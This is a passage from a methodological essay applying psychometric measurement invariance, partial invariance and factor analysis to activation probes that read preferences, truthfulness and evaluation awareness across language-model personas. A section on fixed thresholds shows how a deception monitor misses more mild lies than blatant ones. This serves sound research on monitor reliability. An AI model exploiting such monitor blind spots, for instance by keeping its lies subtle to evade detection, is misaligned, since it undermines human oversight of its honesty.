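Measurement invariance concerns the reading to expect for a given latent preference, but someone using a probe has the reading and wants to infer the preference. Sočan (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Invariance*, proves that scalar invariance isn't enough for this. Even if a test has the same loadings and intercepts in two groups, people from different groups can have the same test score but different expected values of the latent trait.

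The reason is that a high score is usually partly luck, in the sense that its error is more likely to be positive than negative. The best estimate of the latent value therefore lies somewhere between the score and the average for the person's group. On Sočan's assumptions, which are those of the factor model with a single latent variable, the estimate is

κ(1 − ω) + ωC

C is the score converted to the latent scale by subtracting the intercept and dividing by the loading. Sočan considers a sum of several items, so he uses the sums of their intercepts and loadings. κ is the group's latent mean, which we have been calling α. McDonald's omega, ω, is the proportion of the variance in scores that comes from the latent variable. For a single probe, it equals λ²ψ/(λ²ψ + θ), where ψ is the variance of the latent preference and θ is the error variance. The estimate equals C when ω is 1, because the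 score contains no error, and κ when ω is 0, because the score contains no information about the latent variable.

Let R be the reference group, whose latent mean we set to zero, and F the group we compare with it, whose latent mean is κ. Subtracting the estimate for R from the estimate for F gives the gap:

κ(1 − ω_F) + (ω_F − ω_R)C

Suppose the Assistant is the reference and the slacker is the comparison, and the slacker's true mean preference is half a unit lower (κ = −0.5). Suppose also that ω is 0.9 for the Assistant and 0.6 for the slacker, and that both get a reading for some task that converts to C = 1. The expected preference is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for the Assistant and −0.5 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.4 for the slacker. Of the −0.5 gap, −0.2 comes from the slacker's lower mean and −0.3 from its less reliable readings. So the slacker probably likes the task much less than the Assistant does, even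 though their readings are identical and the probe has no intercept bias.

The gap can also change sign. At C = −2, the expected preferences are −1.8 for the Assistant and −1.4 for the slacker, so the same reading indicates a stronger dislike in the Assistant. Strict invariance wouldn't solve the problem, because ω depends on how much the latent preference varies as well as on the error variance. A persona that likes all tasks about equally will have a lower ω than one with strong preferences, even if the error variance is the same.

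For good psychological tests, the gap is often small. Sočan reanalysed a ten-item resilience questionnaire, comparing people with more and less education. In the two groups, ω was 0.79 and 0.84, and the means differed by about a third of a standard deviation. The gap exceeded 0.2 standard deviations, his tentative limit for negligible bias, only among people who scored 12 or less out of 40.

On Gemma, the probe's readings for the Assistant account for about 75% of the variance in its utilities. When Gilg and colleagues apply a probe to a prompted persona other than the one they fitted it on, its readings typically correlate with utilities at between 0.4 and 0.7, or 16% to 49% of the variance. These percentages aren't values of ω, since utilities also contain errors and the probe may partly track something else. But they suggest that reliability may differ between personas by far more than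 0.05. If ω were 0.75 for the Assistant and 0.3 for another persona with the same mean, a reading at C = 2 from each would imply preferences 0.9 units apart.

Sočan's formula also assumes that errors average zero in each group. He points out that random error does so by definition, but specific factors may not. Specific factors account for almost all of a probe's error, so the formula may understate the problem.

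### A ridge probe is a predictor

McDonald (2011), in *Measuring Latent Quantities*, distinguishes between measures and predictors of a latent variable. The distinction matters for probes fitted by least squares, which pulls predictions toward the average when the activations don't determine a utility exactly. Suppose the Assistant's readings correlate with its utilities at 0.87 and are well calibrated, so that tasks with a reading of 1.5 have an average utility of 1.5. Tasks with a utility 2 standard deviations above the mean will then get readings only about 1.5 standard deviations above it on average, because the readings shrink by a factor of 0.87², or about 0.75. The readings predict utility well, but they understate how far extreme tasks are from the mean.

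The ridge penalty shrinks the readings further. As α grows, the weights approach zero and every reading approaches the average training utility. The probe's correlation with utilities hardly depends on α, but two probes with nearly the same correlation could give readings with noticeably different spreads.

Shrinkage alone doesn't violate invariance, since we could still compare personas if the loading were 0.75 for all of them. Treating a reading as the best estimate of another persona's preference is a problem, because the fitting pulled readings toward the average of the Assistant's utilities by an amount suited to the Assistant. For the slacker, the best estimate would use the slacker's own average and reliability, as in Sočan's formula.

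### Good predictions and invariant measurements

This suggests a different standard for judging a probe. *A Study of Statistical Power and Type I Errors* (Olivera Aguilar, 2010) defines predictive invariance to mean that people with the same test score have the same distribution of some later outcome, or criterion, whichever group they belong to. For a probe, the criterion could be the model's stated willingness to do a task. Predictive invariance is easier to check than measurement invariance because it involves only observed variables. It seems a reasonable requirement for a probe, but it usually conflicts with measurement invariance.

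Suppose a probe has an intercept of 0, a loading of 1 and ω = 0.8 for both the Assistant and the slacker. Their latent preferences have the same variance, but the mean is 0 for the Assistant and −1 for the slacker. Suppose also that the stated ratings are correct on average for both personas, and that their errors are unrelated to the probe's. The best prediction of a rating from a reading y is then 0.8y for the Assistant and 0.8y − 0.2 for the slacker, so using the Assistant's formula for the slacker would overestimate its ratings by 0.2 at every reading. This happens even though the probe and the ratings are both invariant, because the readings contain error and the slacker likes its work less on average. A researcher who saw the discrepancy might wrongly blame the probe.

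We could remove the discrepancy and use the same formula for both personas by subtracting 0.25 from all of the slacker's readings, since 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2. But this would introduce intercept bias, so the slacker would get a lower reading than the Assistant for a task they liked equally. Borsboom, Romeijn and Wicherts (2008), in *Measurement Invariance Versus Selection Invariance*, describe the same perverse remedy for tests of people, making predictions agree by adding items biased against the lower-scoring group. They conclude that psychologists should define test bias by measurement invariance rather than by whether predictions agree.

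The psychometrician Roger Millsap proved that this conflict is general. Under what Sočan calls his duality theorem, measurement invariance and predictive invariance hold together only under restrictive conditions. In a thesis Millsap supervised, Olivera Aguilar explains these conditions for the factor model with one latent variable. Under strict invariance, the regression slopes are equal only if the latent variable has the same variance in both groups. Even then, if the latent means differ, the group with the higher mean has the higher regression intercept. So if the readings contain error, an invariant probe can also be predictively invariant only when the personas have the same average preference and the same spread of preferences, which leaves no difference in average preference to find.

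Success or failure in predicting several personas' ratings with one formula is weak evidence about measurement bias. Millsap and Meredith (1992), in *Inferential conditions in the statistical detection of measurement bias*, conclude that studies relying only on observed measures generally can't diagnose measurement bias or its absence. To tell whether a probe's intercept has shifted, we need a model of the latent preference behind both the probe's readings and the personas' ratings.

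Training a probe on several personas at once runs into the same conflict. It may well improve the correlations. But if each persona's training utilities average zero, as they do after rescaling, the regression favours weights that give every persona the same average reading. These weights will tend to remove w·δ for the training personas, which is helpful, but also any real difference in how much those personas like their work. The resulting probe could predict each persona's utilities very well and still be useless for comparing their averages.

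### Fixed thresholds

Borsboom and colleagues show that even when a test is fully measurement invariant, using a single cut-off to turn readings into decisions generally produces different error rates in groups whose latent distributions differ.

We can adapt their numerical example to a deception monitor. Suppose mild lies have a latent value of 1 and blatant lies a value of 2. The probe's reading is this value plus a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1, and the alarm sounds at any reading above 0. The monitor then misses 16% of mild lies and 2% of blatant ones, whichever persona tells them. If 80% of a subtle persona's lies are mild, the monitor misses about 13% of all its lies. If 80% of a brazen persona's lies are blatant, it misses about 5%. This difference comes entirely from the mix of lies each persona tells.

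Heesen and Romeijn (2022), in *Measurement Invariance, Selection Invariance, and Fair Selection Revisited*, correct a reversed inequality in the original proof and show that the conflict arises for a broad family of distributions, not just normal ones. The test doesn't have to be linear either, as long as the chance of passing it rises with the latent variable. Setting a different cut-off for each group could reduce the differences in error rates, but Borsboom and colleagues note that this is widely considered unfair. A developer has no duty to treat personas alike and could give each its own threshold, but would need to know which persona is active and have enough labelled examples of its lies.

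The table lists what each kind of comparison requires and how a uniform shift affects it.

| Comparison | What it requires | Effect of a uniform shift w·δ |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking tasks within a persona | A positive loading for that persona, and errors that are small compared with the gaps between tasks | None |
| Differences between tasks, compared across personas | Equal loadings (metric invariance) | None |
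| Personas' mean preferences | Equal loadings and intercepts (scalar invariance) | Adds w·δ to the difference in means |
| Single readings from two personas | Scalar invariance, plus equal latent means and equal ω, unless ω is close to 1 for both | Adds w·δ to one of the readings |
| Fixed thresholds | Strict invariance, so that equal latent values have equal chances of crossing the threshold; equal error rates generally also require the same distribution of latent values | Changes how many cases cross the threshold |

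## Partial invariance and how to run the test

Psychological measures often fail tests of scalar invariance. *The Dire Disregard of Measurement Invariance Testing in Psychological Science (2023)* reports that in 174 newly run tests, only 26% reached scalar invariance and 58% failed completely. Persona prompts aren't written with measurement in mind, so we shouldn't expect probes to do better. Researchers therefore need to know what they can still conclude when only some indicators shift between personas.

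Byrne, Shavelson and Muthén proposed partial invariance in 1989 for cases where some indicators deviate. The researcher gives each deviating indicator its own loading or intercept in each group, which psychometricians call freeing the parameter, and keeps the others equal. The indicators that stay equal are the anchors, which the researcher uses to compare the latent means. An indicator with a freed intercept still helps to show how tasks differ within a persona, but it has no influence on the difference between two personas' means, because the free intercept absorbs any remaining gap.

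*The comparability of the universalism value over time and across countries* sets a minimum of two anchors. With only one, the anchor's intercept could have changed by any amount without affecting the model's fit, because there is no other anchor to check it against.

### One set of readings, three answers

Suppose a researcher has five indicators of how much the Assistant and a poet persona each like the same tasks. Four are probes at different late layers and the fifth is a stated rating. After rescaling, all five have a loading of 1 under both personas. From the Assistant to the poet, each probe's average falls by 0.3 and the average rating rises by 0.9.

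When an indicator's loading is 1, the change in its average equals the change in its intercept plus the change in mean preference. Any assumed change in mean preference therefore implies a specific intercept change for each indicator.

| Method | Poet's mean preference minus the Assistant's | Intercept change for each probe | Intercept change for the rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average all five | −0.06 | −0.24 | +0.96 |
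| Free the rating | −0.3 | 0 | +1.2 |
| Anchor on the rating | +0.9 | −1.2 | 0 |

All three rows reproduce the observed averages exactly. More tasks wouldn't help us choose between them, and neither would the covariances, because they don't depend on the intercepts. If we free the rating, the poet likes its work slightly less than the Assistant does but exaggerates when asked. If we anchor on the rating, the poet likes its work much more, and its prompt pushes the activations in a direction that lowers all four probe scores. To tell which indicators are biased, we need to know something about how each of them works.

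A search for the simplest model would free the rating's intercept, because that changes one intercept instead of four. This is a sensible default when the indicators' errors are independent, since four separate biases of exactly −1.2 would be an unlikely coincidence. But late-layer probes tend to share their errors, so a single shift in the activations could produce all four biases. The probes' agreement should therefore count as closer to one piece of evidence than four.

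Lai, Liu and Tse's *Adjusting for partial invariance in latent parameter estimation* describes the general problem. If most parameters deviate in the same direction, an equivalent model has fewer deviations, and the usual methods will select it.

### Alignment and Bayesian approximate invariance

Robitzsch (2022), in *Estimation Methods of the Multiple-Group One-Dimensional Factor Model*, shows that the competing methods differ mainly in how they penalise deviations. In our example, each method looks for the difference in mean preference, α, that minimises

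Σ ρ(dᵢ − α)

where dᵢ is the change in the average of indicator i and ρ is a loss function. If ρ(x) is x², the solution is the mean of the five changes, −0.06. If it is |x|, the solution is the median, −0.3. Partial invariance corresponds to a loss of 1 for any deviation and 0 for none, so it minimises the number of freed intercepts. In our example this also gives −0.3.

Alignment, which Asparouhov and Muthén introduced in 2014, uses a loss close to the square root of |x|, where x is a difference between groups in a loading or intercept. It starts from a configural model, in which every group has its own loadings and intercepts and a latent mean of 0 and variance of 1. It then shifts and rescales each group's latent variable, which leaves the fit unchanged, to minimize the total loss over all the differences. Under a square-root loss, four differences of 0.25 add 2 to the total, while a single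 difference of 1 adds 1. Minimizing the loss therefore tends to leave a few large differences rather than many small ones. For the five intercepts, alignment gives about −0.29, just short of −0.3, because the standard software adds a small constant to keep the loss function smooth.

*Testing for intersectional measurement invariance with the alignment method* treats results as trustworthy if fewer than 25% of the parameters deviate. In our example, one of the five intercepts (20%) deviates after alignment, so the example would pass even if the rating were correct and all four probes were biased.

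Bayesian approximate invariance does not require any intercepts to be exactly equal. The researcher instead assumes in advance that their differences between groups follow a normal distribution around zero with a small variance, such as 0.01. Lek, Oberski and colleagues (2019), in *Approximate Measurement Invariance*, explain that the purpose is to absorb many small measurement differences without searching for each one. A normal prior penalises the square of a deviation, so if the five indicators are equally precise, the estimate should be near −0.06. That leaves a deviation of 0.96 for the rating, almost ten times the prior's standard deviation of 0.1, and the model would fit poorly. Researchers commonly then free the parameters that fall outside the permitted range and refit the model. Freeing only the rating returns the estimate to −0.3.

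The Bayesian method suits small deviations that go in both directions. Lek and colleagues simulated two groups of 500 people with four indicators, a true mean difference of 0.5, and intercept differences of 0.2 that alternated in sign. Forcing the intercepts to be equal gave an estimate of 0.399, while the Bayesian model gave 0.477. That was a single simulated dataset, so chance may account for part of the improvement. With real data, the choice of method can change how many groups appear comparable. In the study of universalism, which covered 15 countries over six survey rounds, exact methods supported comparing the means of 37 of the 90 groups, and the Bayesian method supported comparing 73.

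### What happens when the wrong indicators are flagged

Freeing an unbiased indicator loses some precision. Keeping a biased indicator as an anchor is worse, because the bias passes into the estimated mean difference. Lai and colleagues illustrate this with four items, one of them biased, and a true difference of zero. If a search finds the biased item 80% of the time, and missing it gives an estimate of 0.2, the average error is 0.04. The standard errors also understate the uncertainty, because they are computed as if the researcher had known the final model from the start. A 20-item scale in four groups has 60 equality constraints on the intercepts alone, which gives 2⁶⁰ possible partial-invariance models.

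Lai and colleagues simulated two groups of 100 or 500 people each, answering 6, 12 or 24 items. A stepwise search worked reasonably well when no more than a third of the parameters deviated. When two thirds deviated and each group had 500 people, the search's 95% confidence intervals for the latent mean missed the true value in up to 83% of samples. Alignment did better overall. Across all parameters and conditions, its intervals had a median error rate of about 6%, close to the intended 5%, though its estimates got somewhat worse when the deviations all went the same way.

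These simulations are less reassuring for probes than they seem, because Lai and colleagues balanced the directions of the deviations when they made two thirds of the parameters deviate. They did so because no method could recover the original pattern otherwise. A persona prompt that shifts most of the probes in the same direction creates the unbalanced case. If the rating in our example is right and the true difference is +0.9, the alignment estimate is off by about 1.2, and a larger sample would make the researcher more confident in that estimate without correcting it.

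### Whether comparison requires invariance at all

Robitzsch and Lüdtke (2023), in *Why full, partial, or approximate measurement invariance are not a prerequisite*, reject the rule that groups can be compared only after an invariance test. They point out that scalar invariance means that there are no interactions between items and groups. Researchers report the average effect of a treatment even when it works better for some people than for others, and on this view a difference between groups can likewise be an average over items that show different gaps. If everyone uses the same fixed questionnaire, it doesn't matter that another set of items would have given another answer. Removing a deviating item may make the measure less valid if the deviation reflects a real part of the construct.

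Robitzsch and Lüdtke also deny that partial invariance is inherently better than other methods. Choosing a method means choosing a loss function, and no statistical argument shows that minimising the number of deviations is better than averaging over them. Partial invariance is also awkward with more than two groups, because Poland and Germany may be compared on one set of items and Poland and Austria on another. They consider it equally defensible to fit a model with equal intercepts, knowing that it is wrong, and to use a method that weights every deviation equally.

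Their argument about partial invariance applies fully to probes. The estimate of −0.3 for the poet comes from a recognised procedure, but that doesn't make it better supported than the other two. Their case for averaging is harder to apply because there is no fixed scale of preference indicators. With two late-layer probes instead of four, the average would have been +0.1, and the poet would appear to like its work more than the Assistant does. With ten probes, the average would have been −0.19. There is no reason to think any of these numbers of probes is the correct one.

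Welzel and colleagues argued in 2021 that measures of human values are formative, meaning that the items together make up the construct, as income and education might make up social status. In a reflective measure, the construct causes the answers. Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues reply in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research* that Welzel and colleagues don't give enough theoretical grounds for treating values as formative. Whichever side is right about values, the reflective model is the relevant one for a probe, because a preference doesn't consist of probe readings. A researcher uses a probe in the hope that the preference affects the activations it reads.

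*Don't let MI be misunderstood* treats invariance as a causal concept and represents it with diagrams in which arrows connect causes to effects. In such a diagram, intercept bias is an arrow from the persona prompt to the reading that bypasses preference. Researchers can investigate whether that arrow exists by intervening on the network's activations as well as by fitting models.

Robitzsch and Lüdtke would probably agree with much of this. They accept that researchers need substantive reasons to think their indicators are equivalent, and they note that invariance tests typically can't detect a bias that affects all the items, such as a general response style. For someone with five similar probes, that limitation probably matters more than the dispute about loss functions.

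Raykov (2024), in *Measurement Invariance is Not Sufficient for Meaningful and Valid Group Comparisons*, responded that even invariance isn't enough, because equal parameters in the factor model do not generally guarantee that the constructs are comparable across groups. For example, the Assistant's probe readings and ratings might reflect how much it likes each task, while the poet's reflect how well each task suits a poet. The loadings and intercepts could be identical, but the means would still be averages of two different things.

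This is a real possibility for preference probes. Gilg and colleagues discuss the related suggestion that their probe tracks compliance with the persona prompt. Part of their evidence against it is that steering (adding the probe's direction to the activations) can make a model choose a task that goes against its persona prompt. A multi-group factor analysis can show whether several indicators give consistent results for two personas, but identifying the construct takes other experiments, such as steering.

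### Why significance is a poor criterion

To test invariance, a researcher fits a series of nested models, each with more equality constraints than the last. The chi-square statistic is the discrepancy between a model's predicted means and covariances and the observed ones, multiplied by the sample size. Adding constraints cannot improve the fit. If the constraints are true, the increase in chi-square follows a known distribution whose degrees of freedom equal the number of constraints added. For two personas and five indicators, equal loadings add four constraints, equal intercepts add four more, and equal error variances add five.

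In the example from Lek and colleagues, requiring equal intercepts increased chi-square by 63.1 for three degrees of freedom. Any increase above 7.8 would have been significant at the 5% level.

With a large enough sample, the test detects any violation, however small. Suppose the poet's prompt shifts one indicator by 0.02 standard deviations of the task-to-task error in the difference between the personas. The expected chi-square for a single constraint is then roughly 1 + N × 0.02², where N is the number of tasks. That is 1.4 with 1,000 tasks, 3.4 with 6,000 and 41 with 100,000, and the cut-off for significance is 3.84. Psychologists have to recruit and pay each additional participant, but a probe researcher can generate another 100,000 tasks over a weekend, so whether the result is significant depends mostly on when the researcher stops adding tasks.

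The comparative fit index, or CFI, is much less sensitive to sample size. For a model M, it is usually

CFI = 1 − (χ²_M − df_M) / (χ²_0 − df_0)

where df stands for degrees of freedom and the subscript 0 marks a baseline model in which the indicators are unrelated to one another. The numerator and denominator both grow roughly in proportion to the sample, so their ratio stays about the same. A common rule, based on simulations by Chen, treats a fall of more than 0.01 as a sign that invariance has failed, provided that a second index also gets worse by a set amount. In Lek and colleagues' example, the CFI fell from 0.995 with equal loadings to 0.873 with equal loadings and intercepts, which is a clear failure.

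For probes, the 0.01 rule is better than a significance test, but it may be too strict with many groups, which would matter for anyone comparing hundreds of personas. It also comes from simulations of ordinary factor models with human samples in mind, and the error in a probe's readings has a different source. Most importantly, a change in CFI doesn't measure how wrong a comparison will be. An intercept bias shared by all the indicators in proportion to their loadings leaves the CFI unchanged, however large it is.

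It makes more sense to decide in advance how large an intercept difference would matter, say 0.1 standard deviations of the latent preference, and then check whether the confidence interval for each difference falls within that limit. Adding tasks makes this check more informative, whereas with enough tasks a significance test will reject invariance because of trivial differences.

### The Mechanistic Validity criterion

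Mechanistic Validity, a framework for assessing claims about the internal mechanisms of neural networks, already includes an invariance criterion (M2), under which an instrument should measure the same construct in models of different sizes and families. The criterion requires two results. First, a classifier trained on the weights of GPT-2 Small should transfer to another model with an F1 score above chance (F1 combines the share of flagged cases that are right with the share of true cases found). Second, the metric should not differ significantly across prompt templates (p > 0.05) in a Welch analysis of variance, which compares group averages without assuming equal variances.

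Transfer above chance shows that some of the information carries over. For a preference probe, the equivalent would be a positive transfer correlation. The Assistant probe's readings correlate with the evil persona's utilities at 0.243, which would pass this test, although the readings account for only 6% of the variance in the utilities. Even a correlation of 1 would be compatible with a different loading and intercept.

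More surprisingly, a biased probe can pass the template test just because the researcher collected less data. In the earlier example, the pessimist's readings on five tasks were all too low by 0.8. A Welch test comparing them with the Assistant's readings gives p ≈ 0.15, so the probe passes. If we repeat each of the five values ten times, to get 50 tasks with the same spread, p falls far below 0.001 and the probe fails, even though the bias hasn't changed.

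The deadpan character's readings had the same average as the Assistant's but only 0.4 times the spread, so that probe would pass the test with any number of tasks, despite its unequal loading. A perfectly invariant probe would fail if one persona really liked its work less. The test is more reasonable for its intended use, since two templates that only rephrase a task shouldn't change the quantity being measured. Even then, a non-significant difference isn't evidence of equality unless the confidence interval is narrow. Neither of the framework's two results establishes equal loadings or intercepts.

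Mechanistic Validity's *Measurement Theory* also recommends a check that is more useful here. Campbell and Fiske introduced it in 1959 to compare several constructs, each measured by several methods. Measures of the same construct by different methods should correlate more strongly than measures of different constructs by the same method. For example, a researcher could fit late-layer probes for preference and task difficulty, and collect stated ratings of both. If the two probes correlated more strongly with each other than each did with its own rating, some of the correlation between them would come from the method.

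### The closest published work on probes

As of December 2026, no published study appears to fit a multi-group factor model to probe readings. Two papers discuss the method for language models' questionnaire answers, but neither applies it to activations. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) requires scalar invariance, or equal thresholds for ordered answers, before anyone compares groups. *Position* (2025) describes how to test whether a questionnaire works the same way for language models and people.

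The closest psychometric study of probes is Noël (2026), *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, which examines evaluation awareness, a model's internal representation that it is being tested. Researchers usually look for this by taking the average activations on prompts that announce an evaluation and subtracting the average on prompts that resemble ordinary use. They then score each model by how well the resulting direction separates new examples. Noël wrote six versions of each kind of prompt, combined them into 36 pairs, and placed the same tasks inside each pair.

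Across four Qwen2.5 models, the correlation between this score and the logarithm of model size ranged from −0.99 to +0.94 depending on the pair of prompts. It was positive for 21 pairs and negative for 15. A researcher who wrote only one pair could have concluded either that larger models are more aware of being tested or that they are less aware.

Noël then used generalizability theory, a branch of psychometrics that divides the variation in scores among its sources. Differences between the models accounted for only 0.8% of the variance. The interaction between prompt and model was 13.4 times as large as the one between test item and model, which means that changing the prompts reordered the models far more than changing the items did. On a scale from 0 to 1, the reliability of comparing models was 0.018 with one prompt pair and one sample of items. Unlimited items would raise it only to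 0.021, but unlimited prompt pairs would raise it to 0.541. These figures come from only four models and are imprecise. In two other families, the highest reliability was between 0.012 and 0.263, well below the conventional 0.80.

Noël's prompts changed the direction itself, whereas a persona study typically applies one fixed probe to activations from different prompts, so we can't assume that persona prompts cause as much variation. But a study with thousands of tasks and only one description of each persona has the same design weakness. It can estimate the effect of that description very precisely without showing whether another description of the same character would give the same result.

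*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) comes closer to testing a shift in level. It fine-tuned a model into 30 personas and fitted a new truth probe to each, in addition to the probe fitted on the neutral model. It then applied both kinds of probe to both kinds of model, using 14,400 statements. These were the average readings:

| Model | Neutral probe | Persona's own probe |
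|---|---|---|
| Neutral | −0.891 | −1.317 |
| Fine-tuned persona | −1.242 | −1.606 |

Switching from the neutral model to the persona lowers the mean reading by 0.32, averaged over the two kinds of probe. Switching to the persona's own probe lowers it by 0.395, even though the two probes have a cosine similarity of about 0.97 and were about equally accurate on their training datasets. Probes with similar directions and accuracy can therefore give mean readings that differ by more than the effect a researcher wants to study.

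The drop between models is similar with either probe (0.351 and 0.289), so the choice of probe doesn't explain it. But both probes read the same activations. If fine-tuning shifted those activations for a reason unrelated to what the persona treats as true, both readings would fall, and the design couldn't distinguish that shift from a change in belief.

### A procedure for preference probes

A test of whether a probe measures preference alike under two or more personas could go as follows.

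1. **Choose the comparison.** Decide whether the question is about the gaps between tasks, the personas' average preferences, or single readings, because each comparison has its own requirements. Write down the smallest difference in preference that would change the conclusion, since this determines how much bias is tolerable.

2. **Pick the indicators and anchors before looking at any readings.** Use at least three indicators, and choose at least two anchors that are likely to go wrong for different reasons, such as a late-layer probe and a stated rating. Another candidate is the choice between doing a task and ending the conversation, if there is reason to think that the personas value ending it equally. Generic questions that should matter equally little to every persona might also help to fix the zero point. Give the reason for each anchor in writing. In the poet example, a researcher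 who chose the anchor afterwards could report anything from a small dislike to a strong liking. *A validity-guided workflow* includes a preregistration template with a section for planning invariance tests.

3. **Record the same tasks in every condition.** Keep the layer, token position and task wording fixed. Write several descriptions of each persona and collect readings under all of them. Noël estimates that about nine prompt pairs would be enough to compare models reliably, on the generous assumption that the models differ as much as published scores suggest. The number for personas is unknown, but it is unlikely to be one. If the budget is limited, spend it on more descriptions before adding more tasks.

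4. **Fit the nested models.** Add the constraints in order, from configural to scalar invariance, and go on to strict invariance only if someone will apply a fixed threshold to single readings. Put all the personas in one model, and let an indicator's errors on the same task correlate across personas. Report the chi-square and the change in CFI so that others can compare studies, but judge each constraint by the size of the differences it hides.

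5. **Locate the deviations.** A modification index estimates how much chi-square would fall if a particular parameter were free. The usual search frees the parameter with the largest index, refits, and repeats until every index is below 3.84. With thousands of tasks, this will free parameters that hardly differ, so stop when the remaining differences are within the limit from step 1. Run alignment as well, and look at which indicators deviate together. If all the late-layer probes move one way and everything else moves the other way, treat the probes as a single indicator.

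6. **Report how the conclusion changes with the anchors.** Estimate the difference in mean preference using each plausible anchor or set of anchors, and publish all the estimates. If they have the same sign and similar sizes, the choice of anchor hardly matters. Robitzsch and Lüdtke also suggest treating disagreement among the indicators as an extra source of uncertainty. For the poet, this gives an average of −0.06 with a standard error of about 0.24, if the five indicators are independent, which they aren't. Counting the probes once leaves two estimates, −0.3 and +0.9, and the researcher should report that the sign depends on whether the probes or the ratings are biased.

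## Factor-analytic tests on language models' questionnaire answers

Since 2023, researchers have fitted factor models to language models' questionnaire answers, though they have not yet fitted multi-group factor models to probe readings. They began with personality tests written for people, many of which measure the "Big Five" traits of extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness. Other studies had already scored language models on such tests and reported the results as the models' personalities. This assumes that the tests have measurement invariance between people and language models.

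### Personality tests written for people

Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, first checked whether models contradict themselves. Personality tests include reverse-scored items, such as "I am introverted" on an extraversion scale. On a 1-to-5 scale, the scorer flips answers to these items by subtracting them from 6. Someone who gives 4 to "I am extraverted" should give about 2 to "I am introverted", which flips to 4. A model that gives 4 to both gets scores of 4 and 2. The average gap between ordinary and flipped items is the agree bias, which psychologists usually call acquiescence. It averaged close to zero among a million people who took a 50-item test online, but was 1.5 for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 and 0.6 for GPT-4. GPT-4's bias was higher than that of 89% of people, but not significantly unusual.

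Acquiescence is a form of intercept bias because it raises the answer to every item, regardless of the respondent's traits. If half the items are reverse-scored, it cancels out of the total. A model that answers 4 to everything then averages 3, the midpoint of the scale. Human averages are also near the midpoint, so, as *Position* points out, a model that repeats one answer can look like a typical person. Without reverse-scored items, the bias raises the total score. For example, when asked to rate tasks, a people-pleasing persona might claim to be more willing than the Assistant to do every one. If we also asked each persona how reluctant it was and reverse-scored those answers, much of that difference should disappear.

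Sühr and colleagues tested the factor structure by having each model answer the 60-item Big Five Inventory-2 as 100 different personas. In people, answers to items for the same trait mostly vary together and separately from answers to items for other traits. None of the three models showed this pattern. The researchers then fitted confirmatory factor models, which specify in advance which items belong to which factor. The table shows averages over the five traits for personas that could see their earlier answers. Alpha measures internal consistency, and a comparative fit index (CFI) of at least 0.95 is usually considered acceptable.

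| Respondents | Alpha | CFI, one factor per trait | CFI, three facets per trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| GPT-4 | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.55 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.39 |
| Llama 2 | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.61 |

A factor model with one factor per trait fitted GPT-4's answers about as well as people's, and it fitted neither well. The results for GPT-4 and people differed when the factor model split each trait into three facets, such as sociability and assertiveness within extraversion. Adding a factor for acquiescence made the fit roughly acceptable for the human data, but the software could not find a solution for any of the language models.

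Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024), in *Cognitive Phantoms in LLMs Through the Lens of Latent Variables*, compared 365 British adults with about 400 runs each of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, all without personas. They used a 60-item personality test and a 42-item test of dark traits such as sadism. GPT-4 Turbo gave identical answers to some items in every run, which made factor analysis impossible. On the personality test, the expected six-factor model fitted the human data only moderately (CFI 0.75). It produced correlations above 1 for GPT-3.5 and had no solution for GPT-4. An exploratory analysis, which lets the data determine the factors, found that the main factor for both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 consisted almost entirely of reverse-scored items, as would happen if runs differed in how readily they agree.

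GPT-3.5 scored higher than people on sadistic cruelty, which might have alarmed a safety team that looked only at scale totals. But its runs with higher cruelty scores also tended to have higher scores for honesty and humility (a correlation of 0.40, against −0.33 in people). GPT-4's correlations had the expected negative signs, so a researcher who checked only those could have concluded that the test was valid for GPT-4.

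### High consistency without the right structure

Llama 2 had the highest alpha in the table and the worst fit for one factor. This is possible because alpha depends on the average correlation among the items and not on how the correlations are arranged. For k items with equal variances and an average correlation of r̄,

α = k r̄ / (1 + (k − 1) r̄)

A scale can have a high alpha even when its total adds up two different things. Suppose a 12-item scale consists of two unrelated sets of six items, with correlations of 0.7 between items in the same set and 0 between items in different sets. Of the 66 pairs, 30 are within a set, so the average correlation is 30 × 0.7 / 66 = 0.32 and alpha is 0.85, which most researchers would consider good. A one-factor model can explain only one of the sets, so its CFI in a large sample is about 0.5.

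*Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) rejects factor analysis of simulated personalities as "trivial and irrelevant", partly because human data often fail the same tests. The human CFIs of 0.79 and 0.75 support that claim about human data. A poor fit therefore shows that language models are peculiar only if people fit clearly better on the same items, as they did with the three-facet model. But frequent failures in human samples make many comparisons between groups of people doubtful too, so they are no reason to ignore failures in language models.

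### What counts as a respondent

Factor analysis needs respondents who differ in the trait. If every run of GPT-4 has the same level of extraversion, the latent variance ψ is zero, and so is the part of the covariance matrix that the trait explains (ΛψΛ′). Only noise and habits of answering remain. The analysis would find no extraversion factor even if the questionnaire measured GPT-4's extraversion perfectly, just as it would find none if one person took the same test 400 times in an afternoon.

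Peereboom and colleagues recognise this problem and say they treat each model as a population. They add that if a model is an individual, we should still expect its dark-trait scores to correlate negatively with honesty. This reply doesn't work, because a correlation across runs also requires the traits to vary from run to run. The same objection applies to an example in *Position*, where the item "inventive, finds clever ways to do things" loads at 0.60 on openness in people but only 0.25 across 100 runs of GPT-4. The answers to 18 of the 60 items did not vary at all.

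Using personas as respondents creates real variation, but the researcher determines what kind by choosing the personas. Sühr and colleagues described each persona with a few short facts, such as being vegan, doing yoga and working in marketing. Such facts may not vary along five independent dimensions of personality. If they don't, even a model that played every persona perfectly would not reproduce the Big Five. Using tasks as the units, which suits preference probes, avoids much of this problem because a persona likes some tasks more than others.

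A third option is to treat each model as one respondent. Repeated runs then make a model's score more precise without adding respondents. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* warns against pseudoreplication, which means counting dependent observations as independent ones. With 25 models and 15 runs of each, treating all 375 rows as independent could make standard errors too small by a factor of nearly 4 (the square root of 15). The 25 models may not be independent either, because models from one developer share training data and methods. *Position* notes that a public leaderboard lists about 4,500 models, but many derive from very few pretrained ones, and nobody has settled what a representative sample would be.

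### Invariance across personas

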